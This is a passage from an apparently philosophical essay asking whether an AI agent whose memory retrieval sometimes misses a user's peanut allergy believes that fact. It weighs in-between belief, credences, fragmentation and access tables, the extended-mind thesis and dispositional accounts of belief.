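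Suppose Mara has to decide whether to rely on her agent. In the scattered version, each errand has a 20% chance of a missed retrieval, and so a 10% chance of an unsafe choice. She would have to check every errand or accept the risk. In the patterned version, if the search misses the entry on every booking, half of the bookings will be unsafe and none of the grocery orders will. She could then stop checking the groceries and mention the allergy herself whenever she asked for a table. Answering only "yes", "no" or "in-between" would leave out this difference.

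But Mara may not have the figures. She may have watched the agent buy groceries for a month and never seen it book a restaurant. People talk about beliefs largely to predict what they haven't yet seen, and Schwitzgebel says this works because someone with some of the dispositions in a stereotype tends to have many of the others. That connection doesn't hold in the patterned agent, so Mara can infer little about its bookings from its good answers and safe grocery orders. If she were told that the agent was an "in-between" case, she would at least know not to rely on that inference, although she would still have to test a few bookings to find out what happens.

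### Whether the agent can know what it only half believes

When Ben neglects to allow extra time, his wife might say, "You know the bridge is closed." This sounds natural even if we hesitate to say that he believes it. On the common view that knowledge requires belief, however, Mara's agent can't fully know about the peanuts while only half believing it. ("Know" here has its usual philosophical meaning, which requires more than a true sentence in storage.)

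*Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) challenges the common view that knowledge requires belief. It begins with a 1966 example from the philosopher Colin Radford. A student named Jean is sure that he knows no English history. When asked for dates, he gets many right, including Queen Elizabeth's death in 1603, but he feels that he is guessing. Radford thought Jean knew the date without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge.

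Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel surveyed passers-by on a university campus in Wisconsin to find out whether Radford's judgment was unusual. Each person read one story and answered either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version. In their variant of Radford's example, Kate has studied the date of Elizabeth's death and recited it to a friend a few hours before an exam. When the teacher says that only a minute is left, she panics, recalls nothing, and writes "1603", thinking she is guessing. Two other stories were about Ben and a version of Juliet who is prejudiced against student athletes. In the remaining two, a woman who has just watched a horror film shouts in alarm when her friend turns on a tap, and a husband refuses to accept strong evidence that his wife is having an affair.

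| Story | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
|---|---|---|
| Kate and the exam date | 87% | 37% |
| Ben and the closed bridge | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet and the athletes | 63% | 23% |
| The horror film and the tap | 83% | 30% |
| The husband and the affair | 87% | 67% |
| All five | 77% | 41% |

No one answered both questions, so no one directly said that Kate knew the date but didn't believe it. But if the two groups were alike, at least 87 − 37 = 50% of people would have given that pair of answers to the separate questions. They might have answered differently if they had seen both questions together. Of 40 other people asked whether someone can know something without believing it, 21 said yes.

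People may have avoided saying "believes" because they could use the stronger word "knows". To test this, the researchers had Kate write the wrong year, 1613, so that nobody could say she knew it. Only 27% said she believed it, which suggests that people were not avoiding "believes" just because "knows" was available. The evidence about Kate is still mixed, because 77% said she *thought* Elizabeth died in 1603. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people took "think" to mean "guess". For Ben, whose case is closest to the patterned agent, the difference between 67% and 50% was not statistically significant.

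The surveys show that separating knowledge from belief isn't eccentric, but they don't establish that the two are separate. To argue that they are, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offer a theory based on Gilbert Ryle's remark that "know" refers to a capacity and "believe" to a tendency. A juggler may be able to juggle six balls although she drops them on most attempts. Similarly, Ben can recall that the bridge is closed although he tends to forget it. On this theory, a person can know something if the information is available to guide her actions, but she believes it only if she would use it with some consistency.

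Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel are wary of describing human minds in terms of storage and retrieval, but the description is literally true of a scaffolded agent. Mara told the agent about her own diet, the agent recorded it correctly, and it can use the entry to answer questions and choose food. On the capacity theory, it therefore knows in both versions of the case that she cannot eat peanuts. The ten lucky choices are not evidence of this knowledge, because the entry played no part in them. By contrast, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel assume that Kate wrote "1603" because of what she had learned earlier.

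It is less clear what the agent can do when it books a restaurant. If it can search the whole store but tends to search for the wrong things, it is in much the same position as Ben. If the booking software has no access to the entry, the agent lacks even the capacity to use it there. Where the agent has that capacity, Mara could reasonably complain after a bad booking that it knew about the peanuts, but she shouldn't rely on it to remember them next time.

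## Two rival descriptions: degrees of belief and access by task

We would not need to call Mara's agent an in-between believer if a more familiar description fitted it. Perhaps the agent believes the fact about peanuts to some degree, as people are more or less sure of things. Or perhaps it can access the fact for some tasks but not others.

### Degrees of belief

Many philosophers measure a person's confidence in a claim with a number from 0 to 1, which they call a credence. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.5 thinks rain as likely as not. This should show in both her words and her actions. She will hedge if asked whether it will rain, and she will carry an umbrella if getting wet would be bad enough.

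Rowbottom thinks credences can explain the cases that in-between belief is meant to explain. He imagines a skater who tells himself that the ice is thin, skates warily and pictures disasters, but never warns anyone else. If we counted only his dispositions, we might call him an in-between believer. But he may be a prankster who is sure that the ice is thin and hopes to see somebody fall through it, in which case he has a high credence despite his mixed behaviour. The example works because an unusual desire explains the missing dispositions. Schwitzgebel could treat that desire as an excuse, and Mara's agent has no such desire.

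Schwitzgebel rejects credences mainly because in-between believers, like Ellen with her rule about Spanish nouns, can be confident both when they follow the belief and when they depart from it, whereas a middling credence would make them hesitate.

The same problem arises if we give Mara's agent a credence of 0.8 that she cannot eat peanuts. Suppose that a dish with peanuts would do her 50 units of harm if she cannot eat them, and that avoiding peanuts loses her 1 unit because she gets a slightly worse dish. (These numbers are invented too.) The expected harm of the peanut dish is 0.8 × 50 = 40 units, so the agent should avoid peanuts on all 100 errands. It should do so at any credence above 0.02, since 0.02 × 50 = 1. And if someone asked whether Mara could eat peanuts, it should say something like "Probably not, but check with her."

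The agent does neither. It ignores peanuts on 20 errands, and it answers direct questions without any doubt. The 80% figure measures how often the retriever returns the entry, not how confident the agent is of what the entry says.

### What a defender of credences could answer

A defender could say that credences affect choices only by making them more likely. The formula that Smolin and Wilder fitted to language models works like this, with separate constants for each kind of prompt. With suitable constants, one credence could produce a correct answer to every direct question and a safe choice on 90% of errands, which matches the totals in the scattered version. But this account would not capture the fact that the agent always chooses safely when it has the entry and does no better than chance when it doesn't. To fit the patterned version, the constants for bookings would have to make the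 credence irrelevant there, so the constants rather than the credence would explain where the agent fails.

Measuring the agent's credence by offering it bets, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed for people, would not help either. A bet on whether Mara can eat peanuts mentions both Mara and peanuts, so the search would find the entry, and the agent would bet as confidently as it answers direct questions.

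Rowbottom gives a better answer by making credences relative to background information. He writes D(p, B) for a person's degree of belief in p given background B, and points out that someone can consistently have D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1. If B is a context window without the peanut entry, B₁ is a window with it, and we soften the two values to 0.01 and 0.99, then the agent should disregard peanuts on the 20 errands where the entry is missing from the window and avoid them on the other 80, as it does. This description suits a scaffolded agent unusually well because the model's parameters stay the same all year, so its response to each kind of window does too, and only the window changes.

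The difficulty is deciding what counts as the agent's background information. If everything in the store counts, the agent has the entry on every errand, so its credence is always 0.99 and it should never order satay. If only the context window counts, its credence is 0.01 while it renews Mara's library card, the same as if she had never mentioned peanuts. That leaves out the standing belief, which Schwitzgebel wanted to describe when he objected to shifting credences. Averaging over the errands gives 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794, but an agent with that credence would avoid peanuts every time. A defender therefore also has to explain which information the agent has on which occasions.

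### Access tables

Egan (2021) argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that people need such an account too. In one of his examples, Lucille cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when someone asks whether the name is Gretl, she says, "Yes, of course." No single credence in "Gretl" explains both responses, since the first suggests a low credence and the second a high one. Egan also describes a man whose television goes dark in a power cut, so he goes upstairs to check his email on the computer instead. When the computer won't start, he slaps his forehead. He knew all along that computers need electricity, but he failed to use that knowledge when he decided to go upstairs.

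Egan's remedy is fragmentation, the view that a person has several bodies of belief, each guiding only part of what she does. He compares them to the maps in an atlas, which is opened to different pages for different purposes.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, explain how the same information can be available for one purpose and not another. A telephone directory sorted by number has the same listings as one sorted by name, but a hacker can find a number's owner in seconds with the first and would have to read hundreds of pages of the second. Elga and Rayo describe a person's state of mind with an access table. Each row lists an elicitation condition, which is a kind of situation in which she has to choose or answer, and the information available to her in it.

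In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo put a full set of credences in each row. They say a person should do whatever has the highest expected value according to the credences in the row for her situation. Here is a table for the patterned version of the peanut case, using the credences from above.

| Situation | Is the allergy available? | Credence that Mara cannot eat peanuts | Resulting behaviour |
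|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about Mara and peanuts | Yes | 0.99 | Says she cannot eat them |
| Buying groceries or ordering lunch | Yes | 0.99 | Avoids peanuts |
| Booking a restaurant | No | 0.01 | Disregards peanuts |

Given the stakes described earlier, the agent should avoid peanuts if its credence is above 0.02, so we can use the table to predict what it does in each situation. The table is also more informative than the word "in-between". Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, and only a table shows how they differ. Similarly, an agent that remembered the allergy for bookings but forgot it for groceries would be just as much an in-between believer as Mara's agent, but Mara would need to check different errands.

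Rows cannot always be periods of time. Egan describes a chess player who plays expertly while giving his friends terrible advice about their games, so different beliefs guide his play and his talk at the same moment. Such a split is less likely within one step of Mara's agent, because everything the model writes in that step draws on the same context window. But if the software made two calls to the model at once, the agent could tell Mara's sister about the allergy in one call while booking the satay restaurant in the other.

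Having different information available for different tasks is not necessarily a fault. Egan points out that someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need his beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick. An agent with thousands of entries and a limited context window also does well to leave most of them out, including the one about peanuts when it renews a library card. The agent goes wrong with the bookings because it leaves out an entry it needs.

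### Why scattered misses do not fit a table

In the scattered version, the retriever misses the allergy entry on about one in five errands of every kind. We can't mark the allergy as either available or unavailable in the rows for groceries, lunches or bookings, because the retriever usually finds the entry but sometimes doesn't.

If we gave each errand its own row, the table would have 100 rows, 80 marked "available" and 20 marked "unavailable". It would fit the record perfectly because it would be a copy of the retrieval log, but we couldn't use it to predict what would happen on errand 101.

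We could instead write 0.8 in every row, but the numbers in Elga and Rayo's rows are credences, and an agent with a credence of 0.8 would avoid peanuts on every errand. Elga and Rayo also suggest that a fuller version of the theory could put several sets of credences in one row to represent imprecise opinions, but a list of possible credences would not show how often the agent acts on each.

The table needs another column, which is not part of Elga and Rayo's theory, for the chance that the information is available at all. Let r be that chance for a given kind of errand. The agent chooses unsafely half the time when it lacks the entry, so the expected number of unsafe choices among n errands of that kind is n(1 − r)/2. In the scattered version, r is 0.8 for every kind, which gives 100 × 0.2/2 = 10. In the patterned version, r is 1 for groceries and lunches and 0 for the 20 bookings, which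 gives 0 + 20/2 = 10. The extended table covers both versions and keeps the agent's confidence separate from the reliability of its search.

But in the scattered version every row has the same r, so dividing the errands by task adds nothing. We could just as well say that the agent is sure of the fact and has it available four times in five. Fragmentation is therefore useful for describing the patterned agent but not the scattered one.

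### Whether a table can fit anything

If we can divide tasks as finely as we like, we can draw up an access table for any behaviour. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments therefore explain nothing. A believer in fragments might propose that when the fragment containing a belief is active, the person tends to act as if the belief were true. But Norby finds no meaning for "active" except that the belief is guiding the person's behaviour. The proposal then says only that when she tends to act as if something is true, she tends to act as if it is true. Psychologists could discover the actual conditions under which people recall things, such as a helpful cue. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may manage it when shown the letters "Sal". But those conditions would explain the behaviour without any mention of fragments.

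Elga and Rayo accept that a table with very narrow rows would be a mere list. They reply that a good table has rows narrow enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but still broad enough to describe that behaviour systematically. The three-row table for Mara's agent does both well. It can also be tested, since a run of bookings on which the agent mentioned the allergy unprompted would count against it. Egan considers the problem urgent and unsolved. He mentions that the rows could be constrained by how the subject's mind actually stores information, or by the general principles we use to interpret people.

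Norby's complaint about the word "active" is weaker for a scaffolded agent than for a person, because an engineer can read in the log whether the entry reached the context window before the agent chose. The claim that the agent acts on the entry whenever the entry is in the window is then a real generalization, and Mishra and Mishra's agents, which often failed to act on values in their windows, show that it can be false. The rest of Norby's argument still applies. An engineer who knows how the retriever ranks entries can explain the bad bookings without an access table. The table is more useful to Mara, who has never seen the log and wants to know which errands to check.

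### Tables and the word "believes"

We need a further rule to decide from an access table whether the agent believes that Mara cannot eat peanuts. The simplest would be that a person believes whatever is available to her in at least one row, a rule Elga and Rayo call tempting but do not endorse. It would be far too generous for AI agents, because it would count an entry as a belief even if only a nearly identical question could retrieve it.

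Norby gives another reason to reject such a rule. Suppose someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may still talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. Philosophers call this acceptance. The listener acts as if the tooth is gold in some circumstances, so a rule that requires only this cannot distinguish acceptance from belief. Likewise, Mara might ask her agent to plan a party menu as if one guest couldn't eat shellfish. The agent would leave out the prawns for that task without believing that any guest can't eat shellfish.

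Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the same possibility for language models. They argue that researchers can tell belief from acceptance, or find beliefs that vary between contexts, only by observing a model in many settings. They doubt that the usual test of a model's internal states, a small program trained to detect whether the model represents a statement as true, could do either.

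Drawing on Schwitzgebel, Elga and Rayo suggest as a rough guide that it is appropriate to say a fragmented person believes something if her access table predicts enough of the dispositions in the stereotype for that belief. On this approach, the table spells out the dispositions, but someone still has to judge whether they are enough, so the table neither replaces belief nor competes with the in-between verdict. For the patterned agent, that judgment is as hard as before. In a note, Egan wonders how different Schwitzgebel's account really is from fragmentation, since filling in the details of either raises many of the same questions.

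An interpretivist can use a table as part of the best interpretation, and Dennett's comparison of descriptions by length helps to decide how many rows it should have. Over enough errands, this comparison favours a separate row for bookings, but not 100 separate rows. Elga and Rayo leave open whether each person has one correct table or only tables that are more or less useful to a theorist. Dennett's position is between these two, because he holds that the patterns are real but that two interpretations may capture them equally well.

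### Grading belief on several scales

*Three frameworks for AI mentality*, published in *Frontiers in Psychology* in February 2026, makes a broader proposal. It suggests rating a language model's states on several continuous scales instead of asking whether the model has beliefs. Possible scales include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely the system combines it with other information to draw conclusions, and how much emotion goes with it. The idea comes partly from Egan's earlier work on delusions. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often fail to work out what else would then have to be true. Egan suggested that such a state might lie halfway between belief and imagination.

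The proposal is well suited to comparing different kinds of system. A chess computer's states concern only the game, whereas a language model's cover almost anything people write about. Using several scales captures that difference without implying that the model's states are just like a person's. The paper also notes that what a model picks up from a user often lasts only as long as one context window, or belongs to one user's account. The entry about peanuts lasts much longer than the window, so Mara's agent would score higher for persistence than the same model without a store. Because emotion has its own scale, a low rating there would not hide a high rating for drawing conclusions.

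However, the paper only sketches this approach. It gives no method for measuring the scales or weighing them against each other, and none of the three it names measures how widely a state is available. Both versions of Mara's agent would probably get the same ratings on those three. Each would revise the entry if Mara reported that her doctor had been mistaken, draw the right conclusions whenever it had the entry, and show no distress about satay. A fourth scale for overall availability would give each version 80%, so it would not separate them either. To distinguish an agent that forgets the allergy now and then from one that forgets it on every booking, we would need a separate rating for each kind of task, and those ratings would reproduce the extended access table.

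## Already believing something and being able to look it up

Suppose Mara asks her agent to fetch a snack from the corner shop before it closes. The agent searches its stored entries and finds the one about peanuts, then searches the web and finds the shop's closing time. We would naturally say that it remembered the first fact and found out the second, but the software may handle the two searches in almost the same way. Each time, the model calls a search tool and the returned text goes into the context window. Anyone who says the agent already believed the fact about peanuts therefore has to explain why it didn't already believe the closing time.

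### Dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe

In 1994 Robert Audi distinguished dispositional (or standing) beliefs from mere dispositions to believe. *Epistemic presentism* (Palermos 2018) quotes his test. A person who has a dispositional belief can retrieve its content from memory, whereas someone with only a disposition to believe must first form the belief, for example by inferring it from her other beliefs.

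Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, uses the distinction against William Lycan, who wrote that his wife believed she was less than eighteen feet tall. Paterson objects that if she believed this without ever having considered it, she would also believe that she was under nineteen feet, under twenty feet, and so on to infinity. He prefers to say that she is disposed to believe these things and answers quickly because the beliefs are easy to form. On his view, she can be disposed to answer correctly without already having a believer's dispositions. He compares her to glasses that darken in sunlight. Indoors, the glasses are disposed to darken, but they don't yet have the dispositions of dark glasses.

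By Audi's test, the peanut entry looks like a dispositional belief, because the agent retrieves a sentence with exactly that content. But the agent is at most disposed to believe that Mara cannot eat satay, because it has to infer this from the entry and a fact in the model's parameters. The result also depends on how the information is stored. If the developers had kept only excerpts from conversations, the agent might have only Mara's story of a hospital visit after a bowl of peanut soup, and it would have to infer from this that she cannot eat peanuts.

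Philosophers disagree about where to draw this line even for people. In the comments on Aizawa's blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, David Chalmers accepts that someone who has never thought about flying kangaroos can have the dispositional belief that kangaroos cannot fly, partly because it follows from their other beliefs.

Audi's test is hard to apply to an AI agent mainly because it mentions memory. The agent retrieves web pages as well as its own stored entries, and the test can't separate the two until we know what makes a store the agent's memory. Paterson's glasses don't help with this. If the believer is the language model alone, text from the store changes what it is ready to do in the same way as text from the web. Stored entries are better candidates for belief than web pages only if the believer is the whole scaffolded agent, for which searching the store may be an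 internal step.

### The over-inclusion argument

If belief consists of dispositions, an agent that can search the web may seem to believe far too much:

1. To believe something is to be disposed to answer and act as though it is true.
2. An agent with a reliable web search is disposed to answer correctly, and to act accordingly, on countless matters that it has never looked up.
3. It has these dispositions before it searches.
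4. It therefore already believes countless things that it has never looked up.

The first premise is roughly the traditional dispositional view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as including dispositions to agree with a claim and to rely on it when carrying out plans. The second premise is plausible because if Mara asks when a certain bridge in Lisbon opened, the agent will tell her within seconds, and if she is planning a tour of old bridges, it will use the date. The third premise relies on the ordinary idea that a thing can have a disposition before showing it.

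Critics have raised the same problem for people who carry information around. Palermos calls it "knowledge bloat" and collects several examples. Robert Rupert describes a woman who can reach a telephone directory through her mobile phone and would therefore seem to have beliefs about what everyone's number is. Katalin Farkas imagines Lotte, who has downloaded 37 searchable volumes of European history from a source she trusts completely. Michael Lynch warns that people might turn out to know much of what is online.

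One way to resist the conclusion is to require that an agent use the information without being prompted. Schwitzgebel's dispositional stereotype covers much more than answering questions. An agent that believed a bridge was closed would plan another route even if nobody mentioned bridges, whereas an agent that could merely look it up might never think to do so. This requirement excludes most of the web, but it still admits some information that the agent doesn't believe. An agent told to check the weather before every picnic will use tomorrow's forecast unprompted, yet it doesn't believe the forecast before looking it up. The requirement also excludes part of the agent's own store. Entries that only a direct question can bring up would not count as beliefs, and in the patterned version the peanut entry would not meet the requirement for bookings.

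A dispositionalist could instead require **stability**. Paterson considers the reply that a believer's dispositions must be "sufficiently stable", although he leaves open what that means. If a shop changes the closing time on its website overnight, the agent will give a different answer in the morning, even though nothing in the agent has changed and no new evidence has reached it. Believers don't normally change their minds that way. The peanut entry stays the same until someone edits it. A stability requirement therefore excludes web pages that change often, but not the opening date of the Lisbon bridge or Lotte's history books. It would exclude one of the agent's own entries only if it became hard to retrieve, for example because the store had grown.

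Another reply is that if a search counts as finding something out, the agent didn't already believe it. This reply needs a criterion for finding out. The criterion could be the agent's history, since Mara told the agent about peanuts in March but nobody ever told it about the Lisbon bridge. This would count the peanut entry as a belief and exclude facts on the web. However, it would also exclude a note that a developer typed into the store and the agent has never read. Two agents with identical dispositions could then have different beliefs, which Schwitzgebel's account doesn't allow.

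The difference between finding something out and already believing it could instead depend on how the agent treats what it retrieves. It may compare a website with other sites or check the page's date, but accept its own notes without checking. This difference in dispositions depends on the agent's design. If a careless agent accepts the first web page it sees, this version of the reply would count what is on the web among the things it already believes. It would also exclude the stored notes of a cautious agent that asks Mara to confirm an old note.

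An interpretivist can answer without restricting the dispositions at all, because she has a simpler account of the agent, on which it doesn't know when the bridge opened, wants to know, and believes it can find the date on the web. From this she can predict that it will search, take a few seconds to answer, and have no answer if the connection fails. If she said it had believed all along that the bridge opened on that date, she would have trouble explaining why it searched.

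But she could say much the same about the store. Perhaps Mara's agent starts every errand ignorant of the peanuts, believes that its notes may be useful, and learns about the peanuts afresh each of the 80 times it reads the note. This account explains where each new belief comes from, unlike the earlier suggestion that the agent is ignorant only on the 20 misses. If it is also the simplest account, the agent has no standing belief about peanuts.

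### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998) argues against a story of this kind about a person. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

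Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative that Otto believes only that the museum is at the address in his notebook. We would then have to mention the notebook in explaining almost everything he does, which they think adds nothing because the notebook is as constant in his life as memory is in Inga's. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written "51st Street" in his notebook. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so he and Otto have different beliefs although their brains are the same. An engineer could build such a twin of Mara's agent by changing "peanuts" to "shellfish" in one file.

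Their argument from simplicity works well for the 80 errands on which the agent retrieves the entry. Saying that it believes Mara cannot eat peanuts explains all the safe choices, and adding that it consulted its notes explains no more of them. To explain what went wrong on the other 20, we have to mention the search. In the scattered version, we can still leave the search out of most explanations and treat the rest as lapses, but in the patterned version we need the search to explain what happens in every booking.

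Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- When the information is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting the notebook.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure about the last feature, because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. In his comments on Aizawa's post, Chalmers says that none of the features is necessary, and that even all of them together indicate belief rather than strictly guarantee it. The fewer of them a case has, the less clearly the word "belief" applies.

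Suppose Mara's agent searches its store at the start of every errand. Over 100 errands, it consults its "notebook" every time but sees the peanut entry only 80 times, like an Otto who always opens his notebook but sometimes turns to the wrong page. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto keeps his belief when he is in the shower or in the dark, provided that the information is easily available in most relevant situations. They add that there might be a problem if it were often unavailable when it would be useful. The agent finds the entry on most errands, but 20 failures in 100 could also count as "often".

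They also discuss Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. She still believes what she can retrieve, but they would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle and got mixed results. Mara's agent gets mixed results without any struggle, because the entry either appears immediately or not at all.

The patterned version resembles another of Clark and Chalmers's examples, in which a diner relies on the waiter at his favourite restaurant to remember which meals he likes, but not for much else. Clark and Chalmers allow that trust, reliance and easy access may hold in one domain and not in others. For Mara's agent, these conditions hold for groceries and lunches but not for bookings. Clark and Chalmers also accept that intermediate cases may have no definite answer, or that the answer may depend on the standards of the conversation. This is close to Schwitzgebel's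 view of in-between belief.

The agent meets the condition of automatic endorsement if it acts on the entry whenever the search returns it. Aizawa questions whether memory requires such trust. His character Dotto always recalls people's names correctly but never trusts them when they come to mind. Aizawa thinks these are still real memories. Daniel Weiskopf replies in the comments that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe them. Likewise, if an agent retrieved the peanut entry but refused to rely on it until Mara confirmed it, the agent would have the memory but not yet the belief.

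The condition of past endorsement is more problematic. If the endorsement has to be conscious, none of the entries stored by an agent without consciousness qualify. If we drop the condition, the note the developer typed can qualify, and so can Lotte's history books. Clark and Chalmers expect the Internet to fail several of the conditions for belief unless a person is unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. But an agent with a browser may well be all three, so those conditions do less to prevent us from counting too much as belief for agents than they did for people in 1998.

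Palermos thinks that Clark and Chalmers are right to treat Inga and Otto alike, at least if we define mental states by the roles they play in everyday psychology. We could instead distinguish the two by scientific details of human memory. For example, people remember connections better when they have made them themselves, and Otto's notebook probably doesn't show this effect. But then creatures with a different kind of memory would have no beliefs, even if they behaved like us. Palermos proposes to treat both alike by denying that either has standing beliefs. On this view, which he calls epistemic presentism, people believe only what they are thinking at the moment, and everything else in memory is a disposition to believe.

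On epistemic presentism, the contents of the web don't count as the agent's beliefs, but neither does anything in its own store that it isn't currently considering. Mara's agent would stop believing that she cannot eat peanuts whenever it no longer had the entry in view. Palermos accepts that, on his view, someone who wasn't thinking about breakfast five minutes ago did not then know what she had eaten. Clark and Chalmers acknowledge that denying all standing beliefs may be the most consistent way to reject Otto's, but they call it extreme. Denying them wouldn't help Mara much either, because she would still want to know whether she could count on her agent next week, and would have to ask about its dispositions to believe instead of its beliefs.

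### Fast access and the wiring of the loop

Khan and Lipizzi turn the conditions of constancy and easy access into an engineering requirement. If an agent can search its store much faster than it completes a step of reasoning, it can afford to search at every step. They calculate the number of affordable lookups per step as

f = (β / (1 − β)) × (r / c)

where β is the largest share of the total running time that the designer will allow for memory, r is the time one reasoning step takes, and c is the time one lookup takes. They set β to 0.1 and r to one second. A lookup includes converting the query into an embedding, which can take longer than searching the store.

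| Where the store and the embedding program run | Time per lookup | Affordable lookups per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both locally | About 0.12 ms | About 953 |
| Store locally, embedding over a network | About 202 ms | 0.55 |
| Both over a network | About 312 ms | 0.36 |

When this figure is below one, the agent can't make even one lookup at every step. Khan and Lipizzi argue that a fast store is eligible to be working memory, the part of memory that holds what someone is using at the moment. Whether it is working memory depends on whether developers have set up the loop so that the agent consults the store and acts on what it finds.

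Khan and Lipizzi had models sort through 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded repeats, to show that lookup speed can affect what an agent does. Before each investigation, ordinary code checked the store for an earlier one like it, but it had only 100 milliseconds per turn for lookups. With a local store, the agents ran none of the 12 possible duplicate investigations. With an extra 110 milliseconds of delay per lookup, the code had no time for any checks, and the agents ran 7.2 duplicates on average. Khan and Lipizzi say this loop meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions because the code consults the store before every investigation. They don't claim this for their trip-planning agents, which had equally fast stores but read them only once per run.

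For Mara's agent, how the store is connected to its decisions matters more than how fast it can search the store. A slow search for dietary needs before every booking would help Mara more than an instant search for theatres. In the experiment, the delay did damage only because lookup time was limited. Agents that loaded the store's contents at the start of each turn repeated only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations on average. Khan and Lipizzi's formula also classifies Otto's notebook as long-term memory, though it takes seconds to consult, so slow access is compatible with standing belief.

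The criterion also doesn't solve the problem of over-inclusion. A local copy of an encyclopedia could be just as fast, and developers could make the agent consult it before every statement. The copy would then meet both of Khan and Lipizzi's requirements, and the agent would seem to believe the entire encyclopedia.

Khan and Lipizzi also consider Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa's objection to the extended mind, which is that a resource might supply information to someone's thinking without being part of it, however close and reliable the connection. Khan and Lipizzi accept that no measurement of speed could rule this out. They claim only that a fast store can play the same role as the context window, which researchers already call the agent's working memory. They add that anyone who rejects that way of talking can still accept their measurements.

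This reply limits their claim without answering the objection. But the objection is weaker for a scaffolded agent than for Otto, because Otto was a complete person before he had a notebook, whereas a scaffolded agent includes its store by definition. Being part of the agent doesn't make a text a belief, though, since developers could build an encyclopedia into an agent that hardly ever used it. We would still have to ask what role each entry plays and, for a representationalist, whether it is the right kind of internal item.

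### When a belief persists, is suspended or ends

Access to a store can also stop completely for a while. A sugar cube in a waterproof wrapper doesn't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble. Philosophers call such a disposition masked, because the object keeps it while something else prevents it from showing.

If the developers switch off the agent's retriever for a day, the agent cannot say whether Mara can eat peanuts, and it avoids them only by luck. When they switch the retriever back on, the agent behaves as before, without being told anything more about Mara. The entry and the search program are intact throughout, so the agent's dispositions are masked and its belief persists. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Inga when she is asleep or drunk. The agent is more like Inga drunk, since it keeps acting. While the retriever is off, though, anyone sending the agent for snacks needs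 to know that it can't use what it believes.

In *"The Extended Mind"—Extended*, Fulda describes losing his Internet access for four days and feeling that part of his mind was gone. His experience resembles the agent's Tuesday in some ways, but it doesn't show that he had believed everything he would have looked up. He may just have missed being able to find things out. If Mara's agent loses its web connection for a day, it can't find out when the Lisbon bridge opened, but it has no masked belief about this, because it had no belief about the date to begin with.

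If the retriever stayed off for a year, the comparison with sugar would suggest that the belief lasted the whole year, since a sugar cube stays soluble for as long as it is in its wrapper. But people attribute standing beliefs partly to tell each other what to expect in ordinary circumstances, and by then the agent would ordinarily have no retriever. It seems better to say that the belief is suspended, meaning that the agent no longer has it but would regain it, without having to learn anything, if the retriever were turned back on. (This is not the same as suspending judgment.) As with a half-forgotten name, there need be no exact day on which the belief stops being masked and becomes suspended.

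Deleting the entry normally ends the belief. The agent might keep the belief for a time if the sentence is still in the context window, or for longer if the store holds a duplicate. A backup that only the developers can reach does not preserve the belief. If they restore the entry, the agent regains the belief, much as melted glass becomes brittle again when it cools.

Suppose instead that someone deletes the entry at noon on the Tuesday when the retriever is off. The agent behaves the same that afternoon as it did that morning. But it would have started avoiding peanuts if the developers had switched the retriever on at eleven, and it would not have if they had waited until one, so the belief was masked until noon and lost after that.

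The ordinary misses are not masked, because competition between entries is part of the agent's normal way of working, whereas switching off the retriever interrupts it. The agent would remember the peanuts when it booked a table if someone removed the notes about theatres. But almost any entry would come up if someone removed enough of the others, so treating those notes as a mask, like the wrapper, would make nearly everything in the store count as a belief. Excusing every missed search would have the same result. The agent's dispositions are therefore somewhat unreliable in the scattered version. In the patterned version, it has no disposition to avoid peanuts when booking, and developers who improved that search would be giving it one.

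## Views on which belief needs an internal representation

Switching off the agent's retriever leaves the sentence "Mara cannot eat peanuts" in its file. If the belief is that sentence, the agent has the belief for as long as the file lasts, and there is no need to ask when the belief is masked or suspended. Representationalists hold something close to this, though they also require the representation to play the right causal role. Philosophers call the item that carries the content a vehicle. A person's vehicles would be brain states, which nobody can yet read, but the obvious vehicle in Mara's agent is a line of text that an engineer can read.

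### Fodor's conditions and the belief box

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of the view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his 1987 proposal that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions. The states must be semantically evaluable, which for a belief means it can be true or false, and they must have causal powers. The generalizations of everyday psychology must also be largely true of them, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

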